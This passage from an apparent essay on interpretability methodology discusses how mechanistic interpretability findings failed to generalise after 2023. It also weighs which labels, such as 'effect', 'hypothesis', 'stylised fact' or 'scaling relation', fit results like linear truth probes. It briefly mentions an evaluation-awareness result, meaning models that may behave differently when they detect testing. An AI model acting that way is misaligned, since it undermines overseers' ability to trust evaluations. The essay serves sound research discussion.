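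A field may also attract funding before its findings have been properly tested. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts the enthusiasm of 2023, when researchers decomposed a tiny model with 512 neurons into apparently clear features. Tens of millions of dollars went into the field. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on simple models were failing on real ones, and different teams had produced conflicting maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

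Refusing to generalise is risky too. Developers replace their models every few months, so a finding that applies to only one model is soon obsolete. A team with a new model has to decide which probe, token position and layers to try first, and it can base that decision only on older models. Anyone who runs an old probe on a new model is implicitly relying on a generalisation.

### What other names commit their users to

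"Effect" is the weakest of the usual alternatives to "law". In the Stroop effect, people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink if the word spells a different colour. Calling something an effect means claiming that two conditions differ in a particular direction, but not that the difference is the same size everywhere. The difference between "think" and "don't think" instructions is an effect in this sense, but a probe score of 0.8 isn't unless the user specifies what it is being compared with.

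Someone who calls a claim a hypothesis admits that it is unsettled and should be able to name a result that would count against it. The word requires no minimum of evidence, so it can describe an untested idea or one that has passed several tests. It also signals less caution the more it is repeated, as happened with superposition.

Economists use Nicholas Kaldor's term "stylised facts" for broad tendencies that a theory should explain even if the details vary. One of his was that labour's share of national income stays roughly constant. It has since fallen in many countries, so a stylised fact can stop being true. Calling a pattern a stylised fact means claiming that it is common and large enough to need explaining, while accepting that it has exceptions. No single exception then seems to matter, so anyone who uses the term should report how many cases fit and how many don't.

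Calling a regularity a "scaling relation" commits the writer to a formula, fitted constants with their uncertainty, and the range over which the formula fits. Astronomers use the term for links such as the one between a spiral galaxy's brightness and its rotation speed, often before they agree on the cause. The term describes Wu and Wei's probe-error curves well, and Guide Labs' curves too if the name includes the training recipe. It doesn't suit the evaluation-awareness result, which was reported without an exponent.

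The truth-probe law fails by a wide margin on OLMo-2-1B, but it could still hold as a stylised fact about small transformers. A stylised fact would justify trying a linear probe first on a new model, but not installing one without testing it.
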